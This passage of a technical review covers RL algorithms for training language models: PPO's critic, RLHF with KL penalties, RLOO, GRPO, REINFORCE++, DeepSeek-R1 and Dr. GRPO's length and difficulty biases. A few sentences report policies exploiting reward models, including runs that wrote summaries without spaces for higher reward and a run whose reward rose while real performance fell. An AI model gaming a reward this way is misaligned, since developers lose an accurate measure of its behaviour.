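At $\lambda = 0$ the sound step gets credit and the mistake gets most of the blame, but only because this critic's estimates are correct. A bad critic would make these advantages systematically wrong. Raising $\lambda$ gives more weight to what happened later, which reduces this bias but adds noise. The other parameter, $\gamma$, discounts delayed rewards, and a value below 1 biases the gradient even if the critic is perfect. At the usual robotics setting of 0.99, a reward 1,000 tokens away would count for about 0.00004 of its value, so language-model researchers generally set $\gamma$ to 1.

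They often keep $\lambda$ at 0.95, which matters more in a long rollout than in this three-step one. The weight on later changes halves about every 14 tokens and falls to 0.6% after 100. The advantage of an early token in a long rollout therefore depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions rather than on whether the answer was right.

If $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both equal 1 and the only reward $R$ comes at the end, each intermediate prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They all cancel, leaving

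$$\hat{A}_t = R - V(s_t).$$

This is REINFORCE with a learned baseline that can differ from token to token. The gradient estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the critic is, because $V(s_t)$ depends only on the text before the token. In this setting, the critic can help only by reducing the estimate's variance.

### How much of PPO's lead came from its code

Engstrom and colleagues found nine changes in OpenAI's PPO code that its TRPO code lacked. The changes included rescaling rewards, normalizing sensor readings, setting the networks' starting weights differently and lowering the learning rate over time. None of these depends on clipping, and TRPO can use them too. The team therefore compared both algorithms with and without the code changes on three simulated robots, training at least 80 agents for each estimate. They also trained a version of PPO with the code changes but no clipping.

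| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| TRPO + code changes | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| PPO without code changes | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| PPO | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without clipping | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |

PPO outscored plain TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Without the code changes, PPO trailed TRPO by 56 points on Walker2d and led by 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid. The code changes therefore account for all of PPO's lead on Walker2d, 79% on Hopper and 60% on Humanoid. If the changes are added to TRPO first, they account for about half the lead on Walker2d and 90% on Hopper, and on Humanoid they lift TRPO well above PPO. No single percentage is correct, because the value of PPO's update rule depends on the code around it.

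Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the choice between PPO and TRPO has no significant effect once the code details match, but their 95% confidence intervals don't support this. With code changes, the intervals don't overlap on Walker2d, where PPO does better, or on Humanoid, where TRPO does better. The comparison also somewhat favors TRPO, because the team searched for the best combination of code changes for TRPO but used OpenAI's standard set for PPO.

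The version without clipping did about as well as PPO on Humanoid but clearly worse on Walker2d. These results are far better than the score of −0.39 in the original PPO paper, and the learning rate is a likely reason. Schulman and colleagues removed clipping without changing the learning rate, whereas Engstrom's team retuned it and chose values 5 to 7.5 times lower than PPO's. A lower learning rate makes each step smaller, which, like clipping, keeps the policy from moving too far.

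### A sweep of 250,000 agents

Adding or removing one detail at a time can mislead when details interact. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, put more than 50 design choices into one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. They sorted the choices into eight groups, including network design and advantage estimation. In each experiment they randomized the choices in one group and the learning rate, and kept everything else at a setting known to work. For each option they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, roughly what a researcher could expect after trying 20 random configurations.

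Some of the largest effects came from choices that papers rarely discussed. Making the starting weights in the policy's last layer 100 times smaller alone raised the Humanoid score by 66%. With these smaller weights, the robot's first actions hardly depended on what it sensed. Normalizing the sensor readings was crucial on four of the five robots, while normalizing the critic's targets was crucial on two and harmful on one. Clipping the critic's loss, another feature of OpenAI's code that the PPO paper left out, made performance worse at every threshold.

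PPO's objective beat the alternatives on four robots and was among the best on the fifth. The plain policy gradient did badly on all five, probably because it is not suited to several passes over the same data. Andrychowicz and colleagues did not test TRPO, so this result is consistent with Engstrom's. Some limit on how far the policy moves seems to be essential, and the particular limit matters less. But their score was an average over one or two million training steps, so it favored choices that speed up learning and could miss any that improve the performance eventually reached.

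### The 37 implementation details

Shengyi Huang and colleagues tried to reproduce PPO exactly. Their blog post, *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), traces the revisions of the official code and lists the details needed to match it: 13 core details, 9 for Atari, 9 for robots, 5 for networks with memory and 1 for actions with several parts. For every category except the core details, they compared their version with the official one in three environments, with three runs in each.

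OpenAI's own PPO code gave different results from version to version. On the Atari game Breakout, the reported score was 275 for the 2017 version, 114 for a 2018 version and 409 for the 2020 version. A researcher who compared a new method with the 2018 code could have reported a large gain that switching to the 2020 code would have matched. Some details of the code had no known rationale. For example, one makes the agent press the fire button at the start of certain games, and according to the post, nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI knew where it came from.

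The post does not measure how much each detail contributes, but it describes a check that language-model teams can still use. On the first update after sampling, every importance ratio should be exactly 1. If any ratio differs, the program is computing probabilities differently from when it generated the data.

### From robots to human preferences

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used PPO to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a given style and to summarize text. People picked the best of four outputs, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and PPO trained GPT-2 to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

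A policy can find text that a reward model scores highly and people dislike, so the team also charged the policy for moving away from the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the token-by-token form that became common, the reward is

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \quad \text{plus the reward model's score at the last token.}$$

The logarithm averaged over the policy's own samples equals the KL divergence, so researchers call this a *KL penalty*. It compares the policy with the same reference model throughout training, whereas clipping compares the policy with the copy that generated the current batch, and that copy changes with each batch. Because the penalty is part of the reward, it also affects the advantages, and the critic has to predict future penalties as well as the final score.

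OpenAI used the same approach for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time.

The penalty suited short answers, but it adds up over tokens, so longer answers tend to receive less reward. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) warns that this could keep a model from learning to reason at length. If $\beta$ is 0.05 and the average divergence is 0.01 per token, a 50-token summary loses 0.025 points, but a 5,000-token solution loses 2.5, more than the 1 point it would receive for a correct answer.

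### Why practitioners found PPO costly and fragile

The full method needs four models: the policy, the critic, the reference model and the reward model. Lambert estimates that each takes about 14 GB at 7 billion parameters, so all four take about 56 GB before counting the extra memory that training uses.

The KL penalty was hard to set. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference model. In some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ by up to 2% per update to keep the distance near a target. According to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), most implementations had since gone back to a fixed $\beta$.

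Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's later work on summarization and listed more than 20 details that mattered to the pipeline. One is dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. It makes a token's probability change between two identical calculations, so the ratios no longer start at 1. Their best model, with 6.9 billion parameters, won nearly 80% of comparisons with human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-3.5. Two runs with a 1-billion-parameter model moved very far from the reference and learned to write summaries without spaces between words. These runs achieved higher rewards, even after the penalty, but won less than 20% of comparisons.

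Such failures are visible in the output. Lambert considers the hardest bugs to be silent mistakes, such as attaching the reward to the wrong token or training on the user's prompt, because the program keeps running while the model learns the wrong thing. Some practices also carried over from robotics. The summarization code still clipped the critic's loss, four years after Andrychowicz and colleagues had found that this hurt performance on robots. Clipping may work differently for language models, but the team was reproducing OpenAI's setup and did not test it separately.

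The critic caused particular trouble because poor early predictions make the advantages too noisy to guide the policy. Many teams therefore start the critic from the reward model or train it for a while before updating the policy. OpenAI's team found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for a critic, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their largest policy. Checking answers with a program removes the need for a reward model, but PPO still needs the critic.

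## Dropping the critic with RLOO and GRPO, 2024 to early 2025

In February 2024, researchers at Cohere and at DeepSeek separately proposed training language models without PPO's critic. Cohere's method, RLOO, and DeepSeek's, GRPO, both sample several rollouts for each prompt and use their rewards to compute the baseline. GRPO became the usual starting point for reasoning models after DeepSeek trained R1 with it in January 2025. Comparisons with well-tuned PPO suggest that dropping the critic made training simpler and reduced the compute it needed, but did little to improve final scores.

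### Why a pretrained policy needs a critic less

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that a critic is less useful for training a language model than for training a simulated robot. The robot starts with random weights and acts almost at random, so its rewards vary enormously and a good critic removes a lot of noise. A pretrained language model puts most of its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, which keeps the gradient fairly steady despite the huge vocabulary. The reward also arrives only once, at the end. They therefore treat the whole rollout as a single action, which needs only one baseline, the expected reward for the prompt.

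To test this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO at four values of $\lambda$, which controls how much the advantages rely on the critic's predictions. The reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$, where the critic serves only as a baseline, and fell with each lower value (0.95, 0.5 and 0). Clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm.

Dropping the critic also has a statistical justification. Suppose a policy solves a prompt with probability $p$. With a perfect baseline of $p$, the advantage has a variance of $p(1-p)$. Using the average reward of the other $G-1$ rollouts in the group as the baseline adds sampling noise, which raises the variance to $p(1-p) \cdot G/(G-1)$. The increase is 14% for a group of 8 and less than 2% for a group of 64. A critic that perfectly predicted the success rate of every prompt would remove only this excess.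 To reduce the variance further, it would have to predict from a partial solution whether the answer will be right.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*. They doubted that a critic could easily learn to estimate value accurately at each token, because usually only the last token of a rollout receives a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds that long reasoning makes this harder, because the model may later abandon the approach it began with, so the final answer is hard to predict from the start of a rollout.

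### RLOO

RLOO stands for REINFORCE leave-one-out. For rollout $i$ with reward $R_i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

The baseline leaves out the rollout's own reward, which, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, keeps the gradient estimate exactly unbiased.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested RLOO on summarization and dialogue. GPT-4 compared each output with a reference answer, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won. The method in the second row keeps a learned baseline but removes PPO's clipping and sets $\lambda$ to 1.

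| Method | Baseline | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | critic | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Plain policy gradient | learned | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | running average of all rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 rollouts | the other rollout | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 rollouts | the other three | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

RLOO with four rollouts beat PPO by 10 to 32 points, but only part of this gain came from dropping the critic. With Llama, the gap was 32.1 points. Simplifying PPO while keeping the learned baseline contributed 20.3 points, replacing that baseline with a running average added 3.0, and sampling four rollouts per prompt added the other 8.8. The PPO run may also have gone badly, since its dialogue replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO. None of these tests involved reasoning, and the rewards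 came from a trained reward model.

### GRPO and a worked group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the average reward of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Every token in the rollout receives this advantage. GRPO then applies PPO's clipped objective to each token, averages over the tokens of each rollout and over the group, and subtracts a KL penalty $D_{i,t}$:

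$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\big(A_i\, \rho_{i,t},\ A_i\, \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\big) - \beta D_{i,t}$$

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{1}{G} \left( \frac{\ell_{1,1} + \dots + \ell_{1,|y_1|}}{|y_1|} + \dots + \frac{\ell_{G,1} + \dots + \ell_{G,|y_G|}}{|y_G|} \right) \right]$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio of its token $t$, and $\ell_{i,t}$ is what that token contributes to the objective.

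In a group of eight rollouts with two correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73$ and each wrong one $-0.25 / 0.433 = -0.58$. RLOO compares each rollout with the mean reward of the other seven. For a correct rollout, one of those seven is correct, so the advantage is $1 - 1/7 = +0.86$. For a wrong rollout, two are correct, so it is $0 - 2/7 = -0.29$.

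GRPO's figures are both 2.02 times RLOO's. This holds for any group, with a different factor, because RLOO's advantage is also a multiple of the reward minus the group mean:

$$R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\,\big(R_i - \text{mean}\big)$$

Within a group, then, the two methods differ only by the factor $(G-1)/(G \cdot \text{std})$. Changing the learning rate could cancel a constant factor, but this one depends on how many rollouts succeed. It is 1.75 when four of eight are correct and 2.65 when only one is. GRPO therefore gives prompts different relative weights from RLOO. Both this weighting and the division by rollout length were later disputed.

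### GRPO's KL term

GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward, so the penalty no longer affects the advantages. Let $u$ be a token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current policy. GRPO's penalty for that token is

$$D = u - \log u - 1.$$

Over tokens sampled from the policy, $u$ averages 1, so $D$ has the same average as $-\log u$, and that average is the KL divergence. $D$ is never negative, unlike $-\log u$, which makes the estimate less noisy.

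The gradient of $D$ is $(1-u)\nabla \log \pi$, but the correct gradient of the KL divergence is the average of $-\log u \, \nabla \log \pi$. The two nearly agree when $u$ is close to 1. If the policy has made a token 100 times more likely than the reference does, the weights on $\nabla \log \pi$ are 0.99 for $D$ and 4.6 for the correct gradient, so GRPO pulls the policy back too weakly. If it has made the token 100 times less likely, the weights are −99 and −4.6, and a single sampled token can dominate the update. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a source of instability and recommends the penalty $\frac{1}{2}(\log u)^2$, whose gradient is correct.

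DeepSeek reduced the risk by lowering the penalty coefficient $\beta$ from 0.04 in DeepSeekMath to 0.001 in R1. During R1's training, it also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which keeps $u$ closer to 1.

### REINFORCE++ and scaling by the whole batch

REINFORCE++, which appeared in January 2025, normalizes using statistics from the whole batch of perhaps a thousand rollouts. The basic version subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, then subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation. This version works with one rollout per prompt. A second version, for reasoning tasks, first subtracts the group mean, as GRPO does, but still divides by the batch standard deviation.

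The table applies all four methods to the group of eight rollouts with two correct, leaving out KL penalties. It assumes that half of all rollouts in the batch are correct and that the batch's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4 after each group's mean is subtracted.

| Method | Correct rollout | Wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| REINFORCE++ | +1.00 | −1.00 |
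| REINFORCE++ with group baseline | +1.88 | −0.63 |

The basic version does not account for prompt difficulty, so a wrong answer to a nearly impossible problem counts as much as a wrong answer to an easy one. The version with a group baseline corrects this and, like RLOO, scales every group by the same factor.

Hu, Liu and colleagues object to GRPO's scaling partly because the advantages explode when a group's rewards are nearly equal. This can happen with a reward model's continuous scores, but with rewards of 0 and 1 the largest possible advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, or about 2.6 in a group of eight.

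In their strongest comparison, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python. Averaged over five contests, REINFORCE++ with a group baseline scored 24.1%, GRPO 22.6% and PPO 21.9%. About 70% of the lead over GRPO came from one contest, AIME 2025, and GRPO did slightly better on AIME 2024. In a deliberately extreme test, they trained on only 30 problems. GRPO reached 95% on those problems but 0% on AIME 2025, while basic REINFORCE++ reached 71% and 2.5%. Basic REINFORCE++ also had a pass@16 of 40% on AIME 2025, against 0.4% for GRPO, so it had kept much more variety in its answers.

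### What DeepSeekMath measured

Shao and colleagues applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on worked solutions. They used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 rollouts of up to 1,024 tokens for each. The model's score rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on the easier GSM8K. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test whose problems were not used in the reinforcement learning.

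These runs made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect and the algorithm was essentially REINFORCE with a normalized group baseline and a KL penalty. The team compared GRPO with simpler methods, not with PPO. On a smaller model, GRPO beat a method that trains only on correct rollouts, which suggests that learning from wrong answers helps.

Training improved results under majority voting, which scores the most common of $k$ answers, but not under pass@k. Shao and colleagues concluded that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already find, without giving it new abilities.

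### R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek applied GRPO on a far larger scale to train R1-Zero. The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek did not train R1-Zero on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. Programs determined the reward by checking the answer and the format.

Each update used 32 questions, with 16 rollouts per question. The 10,400 updates used about 5.3 million rollouts in total and took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

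On AIME 2024, mean@k rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised the score to 86.7%. The 77.9% comes from a revised version of the paper and replaces the 71.0% reported in January 2025. The average rollout lengthened throughout training. The model also checked and revised its work more often, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. After 8,200 updates, DeepSeek doubled the maximum rollout length to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the typical length jumped.

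R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make a usable product, DeepSeek first trained the same backbone on a few thousand readable examples and then ran GRPO. It next trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them solutions generated in an earlier stage, and ran GRPO again with added rewards for helpfulness and safety. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, only 1.9 points above R1-Zero, but on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat, it scored 87.6% to R1-Zero's 24.7%. R1's additional stages cost $92,000. Neither that figure nor R1-Zero's cost includes training the backbone or DeepSeek's earlier experiments.

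### How much of the result came from GRPO

The base model mattered far more than the choice between GRPO and PPO. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba, with GRPO for more than 10,000 updates, and it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, about 31 points below R1-Zero. Its shorter length limit may explain some of the gap. DeepSeek's early attempts with 7-billion and 16-billion-parameter models brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. Size was not the only factor, since Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematics, reached 22.3% after about 10,000 updates, against 7.9% for the version Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions.

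DeepSeekMath used GRPO with a trained reward model, but DeepSeek avoided reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because policies learn to exploit them. In one of its runs with a helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. Whether GRPO needs a reward model depends on the task, although *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a method that needs none. PPO works equally well with a checking program in place of a reward model.

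*DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO and GRPO on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$, the default in most open-source code, did considerably worse than GRPO, but PPO with $\lambda = 1$ nearly matched it. This agrees with the Llama experiment of Ahmadian and colleagues. Much of GRPO's apparent advantage over PPO may therefore come from a poor default $\lambda$ carried over from robotics.

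DeepSeek also departed from standard GRPO in R1's first round of reinforcement learning by setting the clipping parameter $\epsilon$ to 10, compared with PPO's usual 0.2. This put the limits on the importance ratio at −9 and 11. Since a ratio of probabilities is never negative, only the upper limit could have any effect. According to the R1 paper, smaller values of $\epsilon$ removed the gradient from too many tokens and hurt performance.

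GRPO's clearest contribution was to make a run of this size easier by removing the critic. Ordinary training with the Adam optimizer needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a critic as large as DeepSeek-V3 would take about 10.7 terabytes. That is about a quarter of the 512 GPUs' total memory, although using lower-precision numbers and moving data off the GPUs can reduce the amount needed. DeepSeek did not publish a PPO run at this scale, so nobody knows how the model would have scored if trained with a critic.

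### Open-Reasoner-Zero and the case for a critic

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provided the best early evidence that PPO could match GRPO on reasoning in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, the same model DeepSeek used for its smaller run, using PPO with $\lambda = \gamma = 1$, a reward of 1 or 0 based only on the answer, and no KL penalty.

| | DeepSeek's run (GRPO) | Open-Reasoner-Zero (PPO) |
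|---|---|---|
| Policy updates | more than 10,000 | 1,200 |
| Rollouts per update | 512 | 8,192 |
| Total rollouts | more than 5 million | about 9.8 million |
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 48.1 |
| MATH500 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 55.0 | 55.5 |

Hu, Zhang and colleagues emphasize that their run needed only a tenth as many training steps. But each step used 16 times as many rollouts, so the run used nearly twice as many rollouts in total. The lead of 1.1 points on AIME equals a third of one problem, well within the noise. The training questions also differed, and Open-Reasoner-Zero finished with 100 updates on especially hard problems. The result shows that PPO works about as well as GRPO on this base model, but not that the critic helped.

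With these settings and one policy update per batch, the team's PPO was equivalent to REINFORCE with a learned baseline, except that it rescaled the advantages across the batch. In their tests on smaller models, $\lambda = 0.95$ made learning slower and less stable, and a KL penalty in either the reward or the loss lowered scores.

### When a critic can be worth its cost

Unlike a group average, a critic can give each token its own baseline. In the earlier example of a three-step wrong solution, an accurate critic gave the step with the mistake the most negative advantage, even at $\lambda = 1$. RLOO and GRPO would give all three steps the same advantage. The difference should matter most in long rollouts whose outcome becomes clear well before the end, provided the critic's predictions reflect this. VAPO, a PPO-based recipe from April 2025, aimed to train such critics.

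A critic is also useful when several attempts at the same task are impractical, for instance because each attempt takes hours or changes something the developer cannot reset. A group baseline needs at least two rollouts per prompt, while a critic can learn from one rollout on each of many prompts. REINFORCE++ handles single rollouts without a critic, but it then has no baseline that reflects the prompt's difficulty.

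A critic as large as a 32-billion-parameter policy takes 512 GB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, more than six 80 GB GPUs can hold. It also has to process every token, both to make predictions and to train. If generating rollouts takes two-thirds of each step and training the policy takes the rest, training the critic lengthens the step by about a third. A critic-free method could use that time to generate more rollouts, so a critic is worthwhile only if it reduces noise more than those extra rollouts would.

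## Dr. GRPO and the dispute over length and difficulty weights, from March 2025

Two months after DeepSeek published R1, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO's formula contains two biases, one from dividing by the length of each rollout and the other from dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. In their experiments, it made wrong answers shorter while accuracy stayed about the same. Researchers still disagree about whether removing the divisions is an improvement, and several papers from 2026 help explain when each division is useful.

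### Length bias

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, then divides it by the number of tokens in the rollout. In the earlier group of eight rollouts with two correct, each wrong rollout had an advantage of −0.58. Each token in a 500-token wrong rollout therefore gets a weight of −0.58/500, or about −0.0012, while each token in a 5,000-token one gets about −0.00012, a tenth as much.

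A complete rollout ends with a stop token. Because GRPO divides by length, training discourages the policy from stopping at token 500 of a wrong answer ten times as strongly as at token 5,000. The policy therefore learns to write longer wrong answers. For correct rollouts, the bias favors brevity, because training reinforces each token of a short correct answer more strongly. REINFORCE has neither effect, since it multiplies the advantage by the sum of the token gradients without dividing by length.

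Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source PPO programs, including the one behind Open-Reasoner-Zero, although PPO's formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every training example fills a window of fixed length, so dividing by length means dividing by a constant.

Dividing each rollout's term by its length also invalidates the proof that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, gives an example in which the expected update makes the policy worse. A policy has three possible answers to a prompt: a wrong one of 100 tokens (probability 10%), a right one of a single token (10%) and a right one of 100 tokens (80%). The update makes the short right answer more likely, but the long right answer loses more probability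 than the short one gains, so the chance of a wrong answer rises.

This reversal is an extreme case, since it requires the short answer to be about 33 times shorter than the others. In one of Schwab's simulations, length-normalized training lost reward at first but later overtook training without length normalization, so a biased update can evidently still do better over a whole run.

### Difficulty bias and the standard-deviation identity

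When rewards are 0 or 1 and $k$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, the mean reward is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{k}{G}\left(1 - \frac{k}{G}\right)} = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

For a group of eight, $\sigma$ is 0.331 with one correct rollout and 0.5 with four. Dividing by $\sigma$ triples the advantages in the first group and doubles them in the second. The division therefore weights a prompt that the policy almost never solves 1.5 times as heavily as one it solves half the time. A prompt that the policy almost always solves gets the same extra weight, because $k = 7$ gives the same $\sigma$ as $k = 1$.

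Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out what this does to the size of an update. Let $g_{\text{right}}$ be the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over the correct rollouts and $g_{\text{wrong}}$ the average over the wrong ones. GRPO's advantage is $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ for each of the $k$ correct rollouts and $-k/(G\sigma)$ for each of the $G-k$ wrong ones. Averaged over the group, both sides get a weight of the same size, $k(G-k)/(G^2\sigma)$. Since $k(G-k)/G^2$ is $\sigma^2$, this weight is simply $\sigma$, and the update for the prompt is

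$$\sigma\,(g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{wrong}}).$$

Without the division by $\sigma$, the update is $\sigma^2(g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{wrong}})$. (This calculation leaves out clipping, the KL penalty and the division by length.)

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | $\sigma$ | GRPO advantages (right, wrong) | Dr. GRPO advantages (right, wrong) | GRPO multiplier $\sigma$ | Dr. GRPO multiplier $\sigma^2$ |
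|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65, −0.38 | +0.875, −0.125 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1, −1 | +0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Both methods give the largest multiplier to a group split evenly between correct and incorrect rollouts. A group with one correct rollout gets 66% of that maximum under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. GRPO therefore favors very hard and very easy prompts only relative to Dr. GRPO.

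Bay and Yearick estimated the size of this effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with a Llama model's success rate on each. With very large groups, problems that the model solves less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would receive 24.7% of the total update under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were much closer, at 17.0% and 14.3%. The gap shrinks because in small groups, the answers to very easy or very hard problems often all receive the same reward. A policy with a 5% success rate gets all eight answers wrong 66% of the time, and the group then contributes nothing to the update under either method.

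### Dr. GRPO and its experiments

Dr. GRPO's objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{L} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon) A_i\big) \right], \qquad A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G),$$

where $L$ is a constant, such as the maximum rollout length. Liu and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty. They reasoned that it keeps the policy in the region where a reward model is accurate, which is unnecessary when a program checks the answers.

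With one update per batch, Dr. GRPO's gradient is the same as RLOO's apart from a constant factor. Dr. GRPO was therefore largely a return to RLOO, which Ahmadian and colleagues had applied to language models 13 months earlier.

For their main comparison, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Rollouts grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising quickly, but only GRPO's rollouts kept growing after the reward leveled off. On five mathematics tests, Dr. GRPO saved tokens because its wrong answers were much shorter, while its accuracy was similar to GRPO's. A Llama model pretrained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

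The paper is better known for a score of 43.3% on AIME 2024, which Liu and colleagues reached by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 27 hours on eight GPUs. They did not repeat this run with ordinary GRPO, so the score is weak evidence of the correction's value. The score also represents only 13 of 30 problems. The model averaged 51.4% over the five tests, compared with 48.0% for PRIME-Zero-7B, a competing model of the same size, but its lead came entirely from AIME. PRIME-Zero-7B was ahead by an average of 2.4 points on the other four tests.

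The apparent gain from training also depends on the prompt template, the wording placed around each question. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 26.5% with Qwen's standard template and 38.2% with no template. The trained model averaged 51.4%, a gain of about 25 points over the first score and 13 over the second. Liu and colleagues conclude that the template damages the model's abilities and that reinforcement learning then rebuilds them.

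### Self-reflection in base models

DeepSeek had attributed the increasing length of R1-Zero's answers, and its habit of checking its own work, to reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, on 500 MATH questions and found that it already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem". Nearly all the other base models they tested did too.

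R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but reflection did not reliably improve accuracy. The team sampled 100 answers to each question on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected. In nearly half the cases, answers with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without it. This comparison does not measure whether reflection might help during training by leading the policy to solutions it would otherwise miss.

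In the same experiment, the average correct answer grew from 621 characters for the backbone to 4,965 for R1-Zero, and the average wrong answer grew from 1,039 to 8,206. Both increased about eightfold. Length bias should lengthen wrong answers and shorten correct ones, so it probably did not cause most of the growth. The comparison is imperfect, though, because R1-Zero also solved harder questions, which need longer solutions.

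Some later papers also play down the bias. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers it minor in GRPO, because the contributions of correct and wrong rollouts roughly balance, but more serious in GSPO, a variant that uses one importance ratio for the whole rollout. *Cliff* (2026) argues that GRPO lengthens answers only when correct rollouts are longer than wrong ones, but its calculation appears to give every token the full advantage, which would leave out the division that Liu and colleagues criticize.

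### Four rules for averaging the loss

Once researchers questioned GRPO's division by length, they needed another way to combine the token losses. Let $\ell$ be the clipped objective for one token, $T$ the length of a rollout, $B$ the number of prompts in a batch and $G$ the number of rollouts per prompt. The four common rules are:

- *Rollout average* (GRPO): average over the tokens of each rollout, then over all rollouts.
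$$\frac{1}{BG} \sum_{\text{prompts}} \sum_{\text{rollouts}} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{\text{tokens}} \ell$$
- *Prompt average*: average over all tokens in a group, then over prompts.
$$\frac{1}{B} \sum_{\text{prompts}} \frac{1}{\sum_{\text{rollouts}} T} \sum_{\text{rollouts}} \sum_{\text{tokens}} \ell$$
- *Token average*: average over all tokens in the batch.
$$\frac{1}{\sum_{\text{prompts}} \sum_{\text{rollouts}} T} \sum_{\text{prompts}} \sum_{\text{rollouts}} \sum_{\text{tokens}} \ell$$
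- *Constant divisor* (Dr. GRPO): add up all the token losses and divide by a fixed number.
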